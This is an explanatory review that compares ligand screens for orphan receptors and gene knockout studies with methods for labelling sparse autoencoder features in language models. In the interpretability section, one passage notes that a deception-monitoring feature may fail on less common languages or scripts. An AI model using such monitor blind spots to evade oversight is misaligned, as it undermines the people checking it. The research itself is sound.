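According to Jobe and Vijayan, pharmacologists reported about ten pairings a year at the peak in the late 1990s and early 2000s. The pace has fallen since 2006, probably because the easy cases are gone, as Argerich and colleagues suggest. The official number of class A orphans has hardly changed in recent years. *Novel approaches leading towards peptide GPCR de‐orphanisation* put it at 84 in 2020, and Argerich and colleagues counted 83 in April 2025. The 2026 review evaluated 67 and left another 17 to specialist subcommittees, for a total of 84.

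One reason is that a screen may measure the wrong signal. In cells with OX1, orexin raises calcium but doesn't change cAMP, so Yanagisawa's group would probably have missed orexin-A if they had measured cAMP. The leading candidate for the orphan receptor GPR31 is now a fatty-acid derivative called 12S-HETE, which has a pEC₅₀ of 9.5 in a test of G protein activation but had no effect in a large screen that measured arrestin. Some natural ligands may turn their receptors off, and a screen for activation would miss those too.

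The test cells may also lack a partner that the receptor needs. The GABA-B receptor, which responds to a common transmitter in the brain, works only as a pair of two different proteins, so a cell that makes only one of them can't show the normal response. Pharmacologists have not found any class A receptors that require such a pairing, but one class A orphan, GPR50, attaches to a melatonin receptor and inhibits it. If that is GPR50's main function, it may not need a ligand. Cells from a distant species may also fold a receptor incorrectly, fail to move it to the surface or surround it with the wrong membrane lipids, according to *Novel RNAi-Mediated Approach to G Protein-Coupled Receptor Deorphanization*.

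In other cases the ligand is missing from the library. The body may make it only in certain cells or under certain conditions, and some ligands come from outside the body. White blood cells, for example, have receptors that respond to a product of bacteria. One screen tested more than 5,000 natural compounds from the body on four orphan receptors, including MRGPRE, and found no ligand for any of them. Researchers have since proposed that MRGPRE responds to a compound that gut bacteria make by joining an amino acid to a bile acid. Alexander and colleagues still count this pairing among those that need more evidence.

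### Receptors that are active without an added ligand

Most receptors signal a little even without an added agonist, which pharmacologists call constitutive activity. Many orphans signal strongly this way, and in cultured cells some are about as active as an ordinary receptor with its agonist, which makes a further rise harder to detect. Researchers have begun to explain this high activity using cryo-electron microscopy, which reconstructs a protein's shape from images of frozen samples.

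Some orphan receptors contain their own agonist. In GPR52 and its close relative GPR21, a loop on the outer side of the receptor folds into the pocket where a ligand would normally bind. Replacing the critical part of the loop with an inert linker removed about 90% of GPR52's activity and 75% of GPR21's, though the two figures come from different assays. In GPR20, one end of the protein chain enters the pocket instead. These receptors may have no separate natural agonist, although other molecules could still regulate them.

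In other orphans, the structures revealed a natural ligand, usually a lipid, already in the pocket. Cells make this ligand constantly, so the receptor is active before the pharmacologist adds anything. These receptors look the same in a standard screen as those with a built-in agonist, and researchers needed structures and chemical analysis to tell them apart. GPR55 combines both kinds of activation. A loop occupies its pocket but moves aside when an agonist binds, and Argerich and colleagues say that nobody knows why it has both.

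### When a pairing counts as established

A ligand that activates a receptor in a dish is only a candidate for the receptor's natural ligand. In 2013, the pharmacology union's nomenclature committee, NC-IUPHAR, set a standard that required at least two peer-reviewed papers from independent studies showing that the ligand acts on the receptor with a potency that fits a biological function. Alexander and colleagues used a longer checklist for their 2026 review, and its main questions appear below with cases they reviewed.

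| Question | Case |
|---|---|
| Has an independent laboratory reproduced the effect? | One group reported that the peptide galanin activates GPR151, but a later study saw no response. |
| Does the ligand reach active concentrations near the receptor? | 9-HODE, a fatty-acid derivative, has an EC₅₀ of about 2,500 nM at GPR132. The blood plasma of healthy rats contains 58 nM. |
| Does the ligand bind to the receptor? | A tagged form of the peptide GPR15L attaches to cells with GPR15 but not to the same cells without it. |
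| Does changing the enzymes that make or destroy the ligand change the receptor's signalling? | Altering an enzyme needed to make a modified form of cholesterol changes signalling through GPR183. |
| Does altering the receptor's gene change the response? | Human skin cells respond less to zinc when researchers reduce their GPR39. |

The committee treats proof of binding as desirable but not essential, since many natural ligands bind too weakly for the usual methods to detect. The question about enzymes is more informative, because a substance that activates a receptor in a dish might never reach it in the body. Changing the body's own supply of the substance shows whether the receptor depends on it. This question is also harder to answer, because researchers must know the enzymes involved and have a way to alter them.

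On a dose-response curve with $n = 1$, the 58 nM of 9-HODE in a healthy rat's plasma would produce only about 2% of the maximum response at GPR132. Inflamed nerve tissue contains much more 9-HODE than healthy nerve tissue, so the pairing is still plausible if the receptor works mainly during inflammation.

At least three experts reviewed each receptor that had a proposed ligand, and the committee did not assign anyone a receptor on which they had published original work. For the 32 receptors whose proposed ligands need more study, the main problems were that no independent laboratory had confirmed the pairing or that nobody knew how much of the ligand is present near the receptor. Five of the 25 receptors without a known natural agonist have synthetic ligands. The ten strongest cases went to further subcommittees. Three of those ten receptors respond to acidity, which researchers could easily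 miss if they tested compounds only at normal pH.

The history of GPR39 shows why the committee insists on independent confirmation. In 2005, a group led by Zhang described obestatin, a peptide from rat stomach that they said reduces appetite by activating GPR39. Their evidence included the binding of radioactively labelled obestatin, according to the review *Obestatin*. Several other laboratories could not reproduce the result, and later the original group could not either. *Role of GPR39 in Neurovascular Homeostasis and Disease* attributes the conflicting results to contaminants in commercial preparations of the peptide.

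Other researchers found that something in fetal bovine serum, a routine ingredient of cell cultures, activated GPR39. The activity disappeared when they added EDTA, a chemical that captures metal ions. Zinc is now the leading candidate. Its EC₅₀, the concentration that produces half the maximum response, is about 20 or 8 micromolar, depending on how the response is measured. But one micromolar of zinc, too little to activate the receptor alone, strengthens its response to certain fatty-acid derivatives, so zinc could be helping another ligand activate it. Some strains of mice without GPR39 are heavier and fatter than normal, so the receptor may well affect metabolism even though obestatin doesn't activate it.

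### What a screen takes for granted

A screen can find a receptor's ligand only if the library contains it. For the orexins, the library was rat brain, whose contents chemists could separate and test without knowing what they were looking for. A negative result rules out only the substances tested, at the concentrations tested, so it is weak evidence that the receptor has no ligand.

The readout must also work before anyone knows the receptor's function. Orexin raised calcium in Yanagisawa's cells, and the group could detect this without knowing whether orexin affected appetite or sleep. They could use the same measurement for different orphans because it relies on signalling pathways that receptors share. A receptor that signals in some other way, or only regulates another receptor, can give no reading even if its role is important.

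Finally, conditions in the dish must be similar enough to those in the body. According to *Orphan GPCRs in diabetes mellitus*, results from engineered cells often don't predict how a receptor behaves in human tissue, partly because the cells contain different amounts of the receptor and of the proteins that relay its signal. A ligand's potency can also differ between species. Kynurenic acid, a candidate ligand for GPR35, is up to 100 times less potent at the human receptor than at the rat receptor. If the difference is 100-fold and $n = 1$, a concentration that produces half the maximum response in rat GPR35 would produce about 1% of the maximum in human GPR35.

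## Searching for the inputs that activate a feature

To screen a feature, researchers run a large corpus of text through the language model and record how active the feature is at every token. They keep the passages that activate it most. A passage of text doesn't need to be purified as a tissue extract does, but researchers still have to identify and describe what the passages have in common.

### From activating passages to a label

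A large dictionary has too many features for people to read through, so researchers give this job to another language model. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 label the neurons of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted the method to SAE features. It has four steps:

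1. Run 10 million tokens of web text through the model in passages of 256 tokens, and store every feature's activations.
2. For each feature, cut out snippets of 32 tokens, mark the tokens that activated the feature and note how strongly they did so.
3. Show the snippets to an "explainer" model, which writes a short label.
4. Show the label to a "scorer" model, which uses it to predict the feature's activity on other snippets.

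For instance, if the marked words in three snippets are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", a good label would be "idioms".

In July 2024, the research group EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 with this method would cost $1,300 using an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. The public website Neuronpedia provides labels from similar pipelines, and several of the studies below use those labels as a baseline.

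Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the snippets that activate a feature most strongly describe those snippets well but often fail on ones that activate it more weakly. Labels based on snippets from the whole range of activations cover more of the feature's activity, though some are too vague to be useful.

### Scoring a label

Bills and colleagues tested each label by having GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activation at every token of a text. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for random guesses.

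This score depends heavily on the test texts. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't", so the label "the word *stop*" is too broad. Suppose the test texts contain 1,000 tokens, ten of which are "stop", and the feature is either on (1) or off (0). If most of the texts activate the feature, "stop" might follow "don't" or "won't" nine times out of ten, and the label would score 0.95. In ordinary text, it might do so only twice, and the label would score 0.45. To save money, researchers usually include many strongly activating passages, which inflates the simulation scores of broad labels.

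Detection is a simpler test. The scorer reads the label and a few texts, and predicts which ones activate the feature. Given the label "words related to the tight end position in American football", it should pick a sentence about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and reject one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. The scorer doesn't have to say which token activates the feature, so it can pick the right text because of the wrong token. A variant called fuzzing checks for this by marking tokens in each text, sometimes the wrong ones, and asking which texts are marked correctly. Paulo and colleagues compared the scores of 600 features and found that simulation scores had a correlation of 0.70 with fuzzing scores but 0.44 with detection scores.

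Random texts make detection too easy because they rarely resemble the texts that activate the feature, so they seldom expose a label that is slightly too broad. A harder test needs specially written near misses, such as "stop" after some other word.

### Agents that test their own labels

Since 2025, researchers have built agents that write such tests and revise the label based on the results. In these programs, a language model chooses the next step. In *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 proposes four labels for a feature from ten strongly activating passages. For each label, GPT-5 writes a text that should activate the feature if the label is right. The program runs this text through the model under study and measures the feature's activation. GPT-5 then accepts, rejects or refines the label, or keeps it and tries another text. It can accept several labels for one feature, which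 suits features with more than one trigger.

One feature of the model Qwen3-4B had the baseline label "English negative contractions using 'n't'". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and narrowed the label to the ending of "can't". For a feature of Gemma 2 2B, the baseline label mentioned locks that coordinate parallel programs but didn't specify the feature's limits. SAGE tested "He turned the lock on the door", found no activation, and recorded that everyday uses of "lock" don't activate the feature.

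Han and colleagues used two measures to compare SAGE with Neuronpedia's method. Generative accuracy is the share of sentences written from the label that raise the feature to at least half of its highest known activation. Predictive accuracy is a simulation score on texts that the labeller has not seen. Averaged over four layers in each of three models, generative accuracy was 0.59 for SAGE and 0.30 for Neuronpedia's method, and predictive accuracy was 0.71 for SAGE and 0.64 for Neuronpedia's method.

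The smaller gain is probably the better guide, because SAGE revises a label until texts written from it activate the feature, which is almost what generative accuracy measures. A very narrow label can also score well on this measure, since triggers that the label leaves out don't affect the score. The sample was small, with ten features per layer.

### Labels based on what a feature promotes

All of these labels describe a feature's trigger. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe its effect instead, in two ways. The cheaper one, VocabProj, needs no text at all. It treats the feature's direction $d_i$ as if it were the model's final activation vector and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary:

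$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(d_i)$$

The model uses the weight matrix $W_U$ to turn its last activations into scores for the next token, and LayerNorm rescales the vector first. The feature should promote the tokens with the highest scores. The other method, TokenChange, amplifies the feature on 32 random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most. In both methods, an explainer model turns the list of tokens into a label.

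To test a label against the feature's effect, Gur-Arieh and colleagues generated text while amplifying the feature, and did the same for two random features. A judge model then picked which of the three sets of text matched the label, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Labels from activating passages generally did worse on this test than labels from either output method, but they were better at predicting which inputs activate the feature. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence usually did best on both tests.

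One of their features is active on sentences about competition in business and finance, and it promotes words about war. Together, the two kinds of evidence suggest that the feature helps the model write phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which mainly reflect patterns in the text, from output features, which mainly influence what the model writes. Both of their scores start from $\ell$, the 20 tokens that score highest when they project the feature's direction onto the vocabulary. If $T$ is the set of tokens that activate the feature most, the input score is the share of $T$ that is also in $\ell$:

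$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|T \cap \ell|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they amplify the feature while the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience,". They take whichever token in $\ell$ the model now ranks highest, and combine its rank $r$ with its probability $p$:

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{amplified}} - P_{\text{normal}}$$

$|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. For any likely token, $r$ is tiny by comparison, so $S_{\text{out}}$ is close to the rise in the token's probability.

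A feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school" over and over, as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Its top tokens are forms of "hair", and moderate amplification made the model write about a girl's hair.

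Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were high in the first half of the network and output scores in the last third, while features in the middle layers scored low on both. A feature with a low output score can still affect the output. For example, the "primary" feature promotes a word that tends to *follow* "primary". The score doesn't include this effect because it only counts tokens in $\ell$.

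The distinction is useful for steering. Arad and colleagues dropped features with low output scores and reported steering results two to three times better than those previously published for SAEs on the same benchmark. The filter accounts for only part of that improvement, because their score without it was already higher than the published one. Filtering raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another. The filter also raises the average by removing concepts whose features steer badly. Prompting the model still scored higher, at about 1.07.

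### DAFI and the whole vocabulary

In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) combine both kinds of evidence in an agent called DAFI (Dual-End Agentic Feature Interpretation). For each feature, DAFI writes one hypothesis about the trigger, one about the effect, and a "functional" hypothesis about how the two are connected. The functional hypothesis comes close to describing a role, though it leaves out the larger capacity the feature helps explain.

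DAFI can start from Neuronpedia's activating passages or find triggers without a corpus by inserting every vocabulary token into a short template and recording which ones activate the feature. The simplest template is the start-of-text marker followed by one token. Gemma 2 2B has 255,994 ordinary tokens, so a full scan with this template requires running the model on that many two-token texts. If the results are unclear, the agent can change the template and scan again.

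This turned up triggers that Neuronpedia's passages did not contain:

- One feature was most active on "endforeach", a keyword from computer code that appeared in none of the passages.
- Another gave no response to any single token. When DAFI put "Despite" before each one, 39 tokens activated the feature, including "soundness" and "flawless".
- The passages for a third feature mostly featured the English word "the". The scan found 22 other tokens that activate it, including "InThe" and the Italian words "nel" and "nella", which mean "in the".

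The scans process fewer token positions than Neuronpedia's corpus only when the number of features is small. A single feature takes about 0.59 million positions on average, against 4.72 million for the corpus. For 100 features, the follow-up scans brought the total to 8.79 million, while one pass through the corpus covers any number of features. The corpus also gave slightly better trigger labels, with a final Input score of 91.4% against 88.5% for labels that started from a scan.

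The Input score rates the trigger hypothesis. A language model writes prompts that should activate the feature if the hypothesis is right, and "boundary" prompts that are close in meaning but should not. (The boundary test comes from George Ma and colleagues' *Revising and falsifying sparse autoencoder feature explanations*, 2025.) Act is the share of the first group that activates the feature, and Bnd is the share of boundary prompts that leave it inactive. The Input score is their harmonic mean:

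$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{2 \times \mathrm{Act} \times \mathrm{Bnd}}{\mathrm{Act} + \mathrm{Bnd}}$$

SAGE's labels averaged 84.6% on Act and 72.8% on Bnd, so their score, the harmonic mean, is 2 × 84.6 × 72.8 / (84.6 + 72.8) = 78.3%. DAFI's labels averaged 91.6% and 91.2%, which gives 91.4%. When the two values differ, the harmonic mean is closer to the lower one than the ordinary average is. A label with an Act of 100% and a Bnd of 20% scores 33%, although the ordinary average is 60%.

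For the feature active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the label "the word *stop*" would get a low Act, because most prompts with "stop" don't activate the feature. The label "*stop* after *don't*" would get a lower Bnd if one of the boundary prompts contained "won't stop". Leaving a trigger out of the label doesn't lower either score if the boundary prompts leave it out too. For the feature active on "InThe" and "nel", a label that covered only the Italian words scored 100% on both, although it left out the English "the" that dominated the corpus passages.

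To rate the effect hypothesis, DAFI amplifies the feature in texts that already activate it. It records the 30 tokens whose scores rise most and the 30 whose scores fall most. A judge model marks the tokens that fit the hypothesis, and the Output score is

$$S_{\text{out}} = \frac{\text{rises that fit} - \text{falls that fit}}{\text{all rises}}$$

Suppose a feature raises "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "sofa" by 1, and lowers "fierce" by 1.5. The hypothesis "affectionate words" fits the first two tokens and scores 5/6, or 0.83. The broader hypothesis "adjectives for animals" also fits "fierce", which the feature lowers, so it scores (5 − 1.5)/6, or 0.58.

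The Functional score is a judge model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the evidence supports the proposed connection between trigger and effect. A feature passes if Act and Bnd both reach 80%, the Output score reaches 0.5 and the Functional score reaches 4. DAFI revises whichever hypothesis fails, for up to ten rounds. Of 250 features, 20 passed before revision and 200 after.

| Method | Features | Input score | Output score | Functional score | Tokens per feature (millions) |
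|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 100 | 78.3% | – | – | 0.80 |
| TokenChange | 100 | – | 27.8% | – | 0.005 |
| Claude Code, limited budget | 25 | 84.0% | 35.0% | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Claude Code, no limit | 25 | 94.0% | 54.8% | 4.0 | 13.3 |
| DAFI | 100 | 91.4% | 66.7% | 4.0 | 0.76 |

Liu and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, the same pipeline and pass marks as DAFI and ran it on the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Without a budget limit, 19 of its 25 features passed, about the same share as for DAFI, but it cost more than 17 times as much. With a budget limit, only two of its features passed, and it still used more tokens than DAFI because it always finished its first round. DAFI's main advantage over a general agent therefore seems to be efficiency.

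The comparison with SAGE and TokenChange is less even, because DAFI revises its hypotheses against the same scores that the table reports. Steering is a more independent test. On a smaller model than Arad and colleagues had used for their benchmark test, choosing features by DAFI's descriptions improved steering by 23% over no selection, while Arad and colleagues' filter gave no gain. (The judge and the settings also differed between the two studies, so this doesn't refute the earlier result.)

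### How often trigger and effect differ in meaning

Both the trigger hypothesis and the effect hypothesis passed for 215 of the 250 features. Liu and colleagues used a language model to sort these features by how trigger and effect were related, then checked its answers. Trigger and effect differed in meaning for 70.7% of the features.

| Relation | Share | Trigger in the example | Tokens that the feature promotes |
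|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent: the same concept | 29.3% | Construction materials | "mortar", "limestone", "blocks" |
| Shift: different concepts with a clear link | 63.7% | Tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" |
| Break: no established link | 7.0% | "Progress" and related words | "whilst", "enquiry" |

Much of the 70.7% comes from a strict definition of "the same". Under the sorting instructions, a broad shared topic doesn't make trigger and effect equivalent. A feature that activates on tourism and promotes holiday destinations therefore counts as a Shift, though many readers would accept "tourism" as a label for it. Two researchers who sorted 40 features by hand agreed on the relation for only 70%. The 7% for Break may be too low, because DAFI keeps revising its hypotheses until a judge sees a connection.

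Gur-Arieh and colleagues had compared the input and output descriptions of 100 features by hand. They judged 41% of the pairs similar and 13% unrelated. In 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input description, and in another 23%, the two described different aspects that made sense together. Both studies suggest that a feature's trigger and effect are usually related, but that researchers can't reliably infer one from the other. A label based only on activating passages is a poor predictor of what steering with the feature will do.

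### When the same meaning fails to activate a feature

A feature may activate on only some of the inputs that fit its description, even when the description is good. If a text fits the description but doesn't activate the feature, either the description is wrong or the feature is unreliable. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separated these possibilities by testing features without descriptions. They showed a language model 15 passages that activate a feature, asked it for ten similar ones, and measured the share of the new passages that activated the feature. They call this share the feature's sensitivity.

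Of 1,347 features with labels that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test, most were active on more than half of the new passages, but 82 were not, and 23 were active on a fifth or fewer. The quality of the new passages did not explain these failures. Human raters, who didn't know where each passage came from, judged 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from its known triggers, compared with 83% of those that did activate it. Sensitivity was lower on average in larger dictionaries. One known cause of low sensitivity is that a specific feature can replace a general one. For example, a feature for mathematics may be inactive on algebra because algebra has its own feature.

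Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested whether features stay active when the same meaning appears in another language or script. Serbian uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a program can convert one to the other letter by letter without loss. Karne could therefore change a sentence's script without changing its language, wording or meaning.

The study used 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, and paraphrases that native speakers had checked. Karne ran them through Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, and recorded which features were active at the last token of each sentence. The test covered features that were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose Neuronpedia labels described a topic or meaning. The miss rate is the share of cases in which such a feature was inactive on another version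 of the same sentence.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

In layer 53, the average miss rate for Serbian was 30.1%, about four times the rate for English paraphrases. Features in that layer also missed Cyrillic sentences 1.35 times as often as the same sentences in Latin script. One feature labeled "Olympic athletes" was active on three versions of a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier but not on the Cyrillic one. Forms that are probably rarer in training data had higher miss rates. English makes up over 40% of web pages in a large public crawl, Russian 6 to 7%, and Serbian less than 0.3%, most of it probably in Latin script.

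The fourfold gap is an upper bound, as Karne notes, because every feature in the test had already been active on an English and a Russian version of the sentence. This selection favours English and Russian over Serbian, but it doesn't favour either Serbian script, so the difference between Latin and Cyrillic is the more reliable result. Results were much the same when Karne included features whose labels described surface form, which suggests that the misses come from the features and not from bad labelling. However, the labels don't show where a feature stops working. Someone who used a feature labelled "deception" to monitor a model could miss deception in a less common language. Another feature may be active in its place, but Karne did not test this.

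### How far the ligand screen carries over

Of the steps borrowed from pharmacology, the readout transfers best to neural networks. Pharmacologists can miss a receptor's response by measuring the wrong signal, whereas an SAE's encoder gives the exact activation of every feature at once. Researchers still have to decide how much activation counts as a response. Karne counts any value above zero, while Han and colleagues require at least half of the feature's known maximum when they measure generative accuracy.

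In one respect, though, a positive result is less informative for a feature than for a receptor. Calcium rises when the receptor has set off a response in the cell, so the screen shows an effect. A feature's activation shows only that the encoder has detected something. The hypothetical feature for Korean text would pass an input screen even though no later layer used it.

Choosing which inputs to test is a bigger problem. A chemist can list the compounds in a library and say afterwards which ones had no effect, but there is no such list of texts. DAFI can test every token individually, but the vocabulary of Gemma 2 2B allows about 66 billion pairs of tokens and 17 quadrillion triples, so complete scans soon become impractical. A corpus is more like a tissue extract in that it contains natural candidates, but only those present in the sample. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features for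 Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% were never active in 10 million tokens of one corpus. When they switched to a corpus closer to the SAE's training data, the share fell to 1%, so most of the inactive features had been inactive because the first sample lacked the inputs that activate them.

Researchers can also label a feature from its direction alone, without the library. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) inserts the direction into a language model's activations and trains the model's later layers to describe it in words. The trained model can also describe features from dictionaries it was not trained on. But the direction is what a feature adds to the activations, while the encoder's weights determine when the feature is active, so researchers still have to test a description of the trigger on real inputs.

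Researchers can also build inputs that activate a feature, and these raise the same question as surrogate ligands. Gur-Arieh and colleagues made prompts for 1,850 features of Gemma 2 2B that Neuronpedia listed as "dead" (never active), using the tokens that each feature promotes or suppresses. The prompts activated 62% of the features in dictionaries for the residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its output), but only 9% of those in dictionaries for the MLPs (the blocks of neurons within each layer).

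In 73% of the successes, the prompt was just the opening marker and one token. Such a prompt may be only a surrogate trigger, as sucralose is only a surrogate ligand for the receptor GPR52. To check, researchers could measure how often the constructed trigger occurs in ordinary text and whether it activates the feature as strongly there, much as biologists measure a ligand's concentration near its receptor.

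Test conditions are less of a worry than in pharmacology because researchers study the feature in its original network rather than in a borrowed cell. But shortening the text does change the conditions. Tian and colleagues kept only features that were common enough to study and that usually stayed active in passages cut to about 20 tokens. Only 2,061 of 10,000 features met both requirements. A feature that needs a paragraph of context can therefore look dead in a screen of short texts, as the "Despite" feature did when DAFI tested single tokens.

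## What gene knockouts reveal and what they miss

Biologists discovered orexin's role in sleep only by studying mice without the orexin gene, as the screen that found orexin had not revealed it. A knockout experiment requires no guess about what the gene does, but somebody has to notice what changed. The result also depends on how biologists disable the gene and how the organism copes with the loss.

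### Deleting, cutting and silencing genes

Genes are easiest to delete in baker's yeast, because a yeast cell will swap part of its DNA for an incoming piece with matching ends. *The Yeast Deletion Collection* (Giaever and Nislow, 2014) describes how a group of laboratories used this to delete almost every yeast gene between 1998 and 2002. For each gene, the laboratories built a piece of DNA that makes cells resistant to a drug, with ends that match the DNA on either side of the gene. In some cells this piece replaced the whole gene, and the drug killed the others.

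Most strains also carry two unique 20-letter barcodes. Researchers can therefore grow thousands of strains in one flask under some stress and count the barcodes afterwards. If a strain has become rare, the gene it lacks helps yeast grow under that stress.

Mouse geneticists disable a gene in embryonic stem cells and breed mice from those cells. They then cross two mice that each have one working copy of the gene, and about a quarter of the offspring should have no working copy.

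CRISPR-Cas9 works in many species. A short guide RNA leads the enzyme Cas9 to the gene, Cas9 cuts the DNA, and the cell often adds or loses a few letters when it repairs the cut. This usually ruins the protein. But cells read genes three letters at a time, so the protein may still work if the cell adds or loses a multiple of three letters.

Biologists can also use a knockdown, which silences a gene without changing its DNA. In RNA interference (RNAi), they make cells produce an RNA that matches the gene's messenger RNA, which the cells then destroy. They can limit the knockdown to one tissue, but the RNA sometimes silences other genes too.

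CRISPR interference (CRISPRi) uses a form of Cas9 that cannot cut DNA and carries a protein that switches the target gene off. Replogle, Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping information-rich genotype-phenotype landscapes with genome-scale Perturb-seq*, preferred it to cutting because the loss of gene function is more uniform from cell to cell. Cutting also triggers the cell's response to DNA damage, which changes the activity of other genes. CRISPRi typically reduced the target gene's messenger RNA by 85.5% in one of their two human cell lines and 91.6% in the other.

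### Taking the mutant to the opera

Many of the first knockout mice looked healthy, even some that lacked genes shared by many species. When colleagues discussed such results, the biologist Lewis Wolpert would ask whether anyone had taken the mutant to the opera. Xie, Bekpen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Dedicated transcriptomics combined with power analysis lead to functional understanding of genes* that he meant a mutant can pass every obvious test and still lack something that matters in a situation nobody has tried.

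Yeast geneticists can test mutants under many conditions. Only 34% of baker's yeast deletion mutants show a growth phenotype under a standard condition, but 97% show one under some specific chemical or environmental condition, according to Rodríguez-López, Bordin and colleagues (2023), in *Broad functional profiling of fission yeast proteins using phenomics and machine learning*. In their own experiments on fission yeast, mutants that grew slowly only on a minimal medium often lacked genes for making amino acids. A rich medium supplies the amino acids, so the cells don't need those genes to grow normally there.

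Rodríguez-López and colleagues grew 3,509 fission yeast deletion mutants under 131 conditions and found a phenotype for 99.6% of those they could measure. That percentage is less impressive than it looks because, outside the standard media, they counted any difference in colony size of 10% or more as a phenotype, based on four repeats and no significance test. If chance alone produced such a difference in 2% of conditions, about 93% of mutants would show at least one over 129 conditions.

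Each mutant had a phenotype in about 30 conditions on average, which is more convincing. The average was 19 for mutants of 124 genes that people share with fission yeast but that nobody had studied in any species. This lower number may partly explain why biologists had overlooked these genes.

Whether a knockout shows an effect can depend even on the dose of the chemical used to test it. 495 mutants were sensitive to a low dose of hydrogen peroxide and 220 to a high dose, but only 96 were sensitive to both.

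Xie and colleagues studied two genes of unknown function that had arisen recently in mouse evolution and whose loss had no obvious effect. Mice lacking one of these genes covered a median of 42 metres in an open arena, against 48 metres for normal mice. The team then measured the activity of all genes in at least ten knockout and ten normal mice per comparison, more than such studies usually include, and found small changes in the activity of thousands of genes.

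The cause of these changes is harder to identify. Deleting one of the two genes also removed part of an overlapping RNA gene on the opposite DNA strand. A small shift in thousands of genes shows that the deleted gene matters, but not what its product does.

### A standard set of tests for mice

A laboratory tends to test for what it already studies, so a group that works on behaviour can easily miss an immune disorder. The International Mouse Phenotyping Consortium was set up to avoid this. *IMPC impact on preclinical mouse models* (Hölter, Cacheiro et al., 2025) describes a network of 21 institutions that aims to knock out every protein-coding gene that mice share with people, and to put each line of mice through the same tests.

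Brommage, Powell and Vogel (2019), in *Predicting human disease mutations and identifying drug targets*, compare the consortium's work with an earlier campaign by the company Lexicon Pharmaceuticals. The consortium generally tests seven males and seven females per line and compares them with a shared pool of normal mice. The tests cover:

- hearing, eyesight and behaviour;
- the heart, blood cells, blood chemistry and immune system;
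- metabolism, body composition and bone density.

The technicians generally don't know what the gene is supposed to do. By 2017, the consortium had linked genes to traits in 9,942 cases, 90% of them not previously reported. Some of these links must be wrong, since the tests had an average false-positive rate of 11.4%, according to a statistical model. Lexicon started with only eight mice per line but repeated its tests on a second group, which exposed many false positives.

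The consortium has missed some phenotypes as well. People with a faulty *SGLT2* gene lose sugar in their urine, and so did Lexicon's knockout mice. The consortium reported no phenotype in its own *SGLT2* knockouts, but it had tested them only for immune traits.

Hölter and colleagues add that all the consortium's mice come from one inbred strain. The same knockout can have different effects in other strains because their other genes differ.

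### Silencing 260 unknown genes in flies

The consortium tests both known and unknown genes, while Rocha and colleagues concentrated on the unknown ones. They chose genes from their database that flies share with people and that had very low "knownness" scores, then used RNAi to silence them in fruit flies. Flies suit this work because they have fewer duplicate genes than people do.

Rocha and colleagues began with 358 genes, and silencing 162 of them killed all or nearly all of the flies. Other researchers then found that in some of the fly lines, the inserted DNA that produces the silencing RNA sits at a place in the genome where it harms development whichever gene the RNA targets. Rocha and colleagues discarded 98 such lines, all but one of which had looked lethal. Of the remaining 260 genes, 62 (24%) were needed for viability.

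They tested the other 198 for subtler effects, which earlier geneticists were more likely to have missed:

| Test | Genes whose silencing had a clear effect |
|---|---|
| Male fertility | 12, of which 7 left males almost completely sterile |
| Female fertility | 2 |
| Survival without amino acids | 8 prolonged it, 1 shortened it |
| Survival of a toxic oxidant | 11 prolonged it |
| Climbing speed at eight days | 6 |

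They also measured wing growth and the build-up of clumped protein in the eye. Outside evidence supports many of the fertility results. During the project, geneticists sequencing patients' DNA found that the human counterparts of five of the 12 male-fertility genes cause a disease of the cilia. Cilia are beating hairs, and the machinery that moves them also drives the tails of sperm.

RNAi can silence the wrong gene, so Rocha and colleagues disrupted four of the fertility genes with CRISPR-Cas9. Two were necessary for male fertility. Flies lacking only one of the other two had normal fertility, and the researchers presume that the RNAi had affected other genes.

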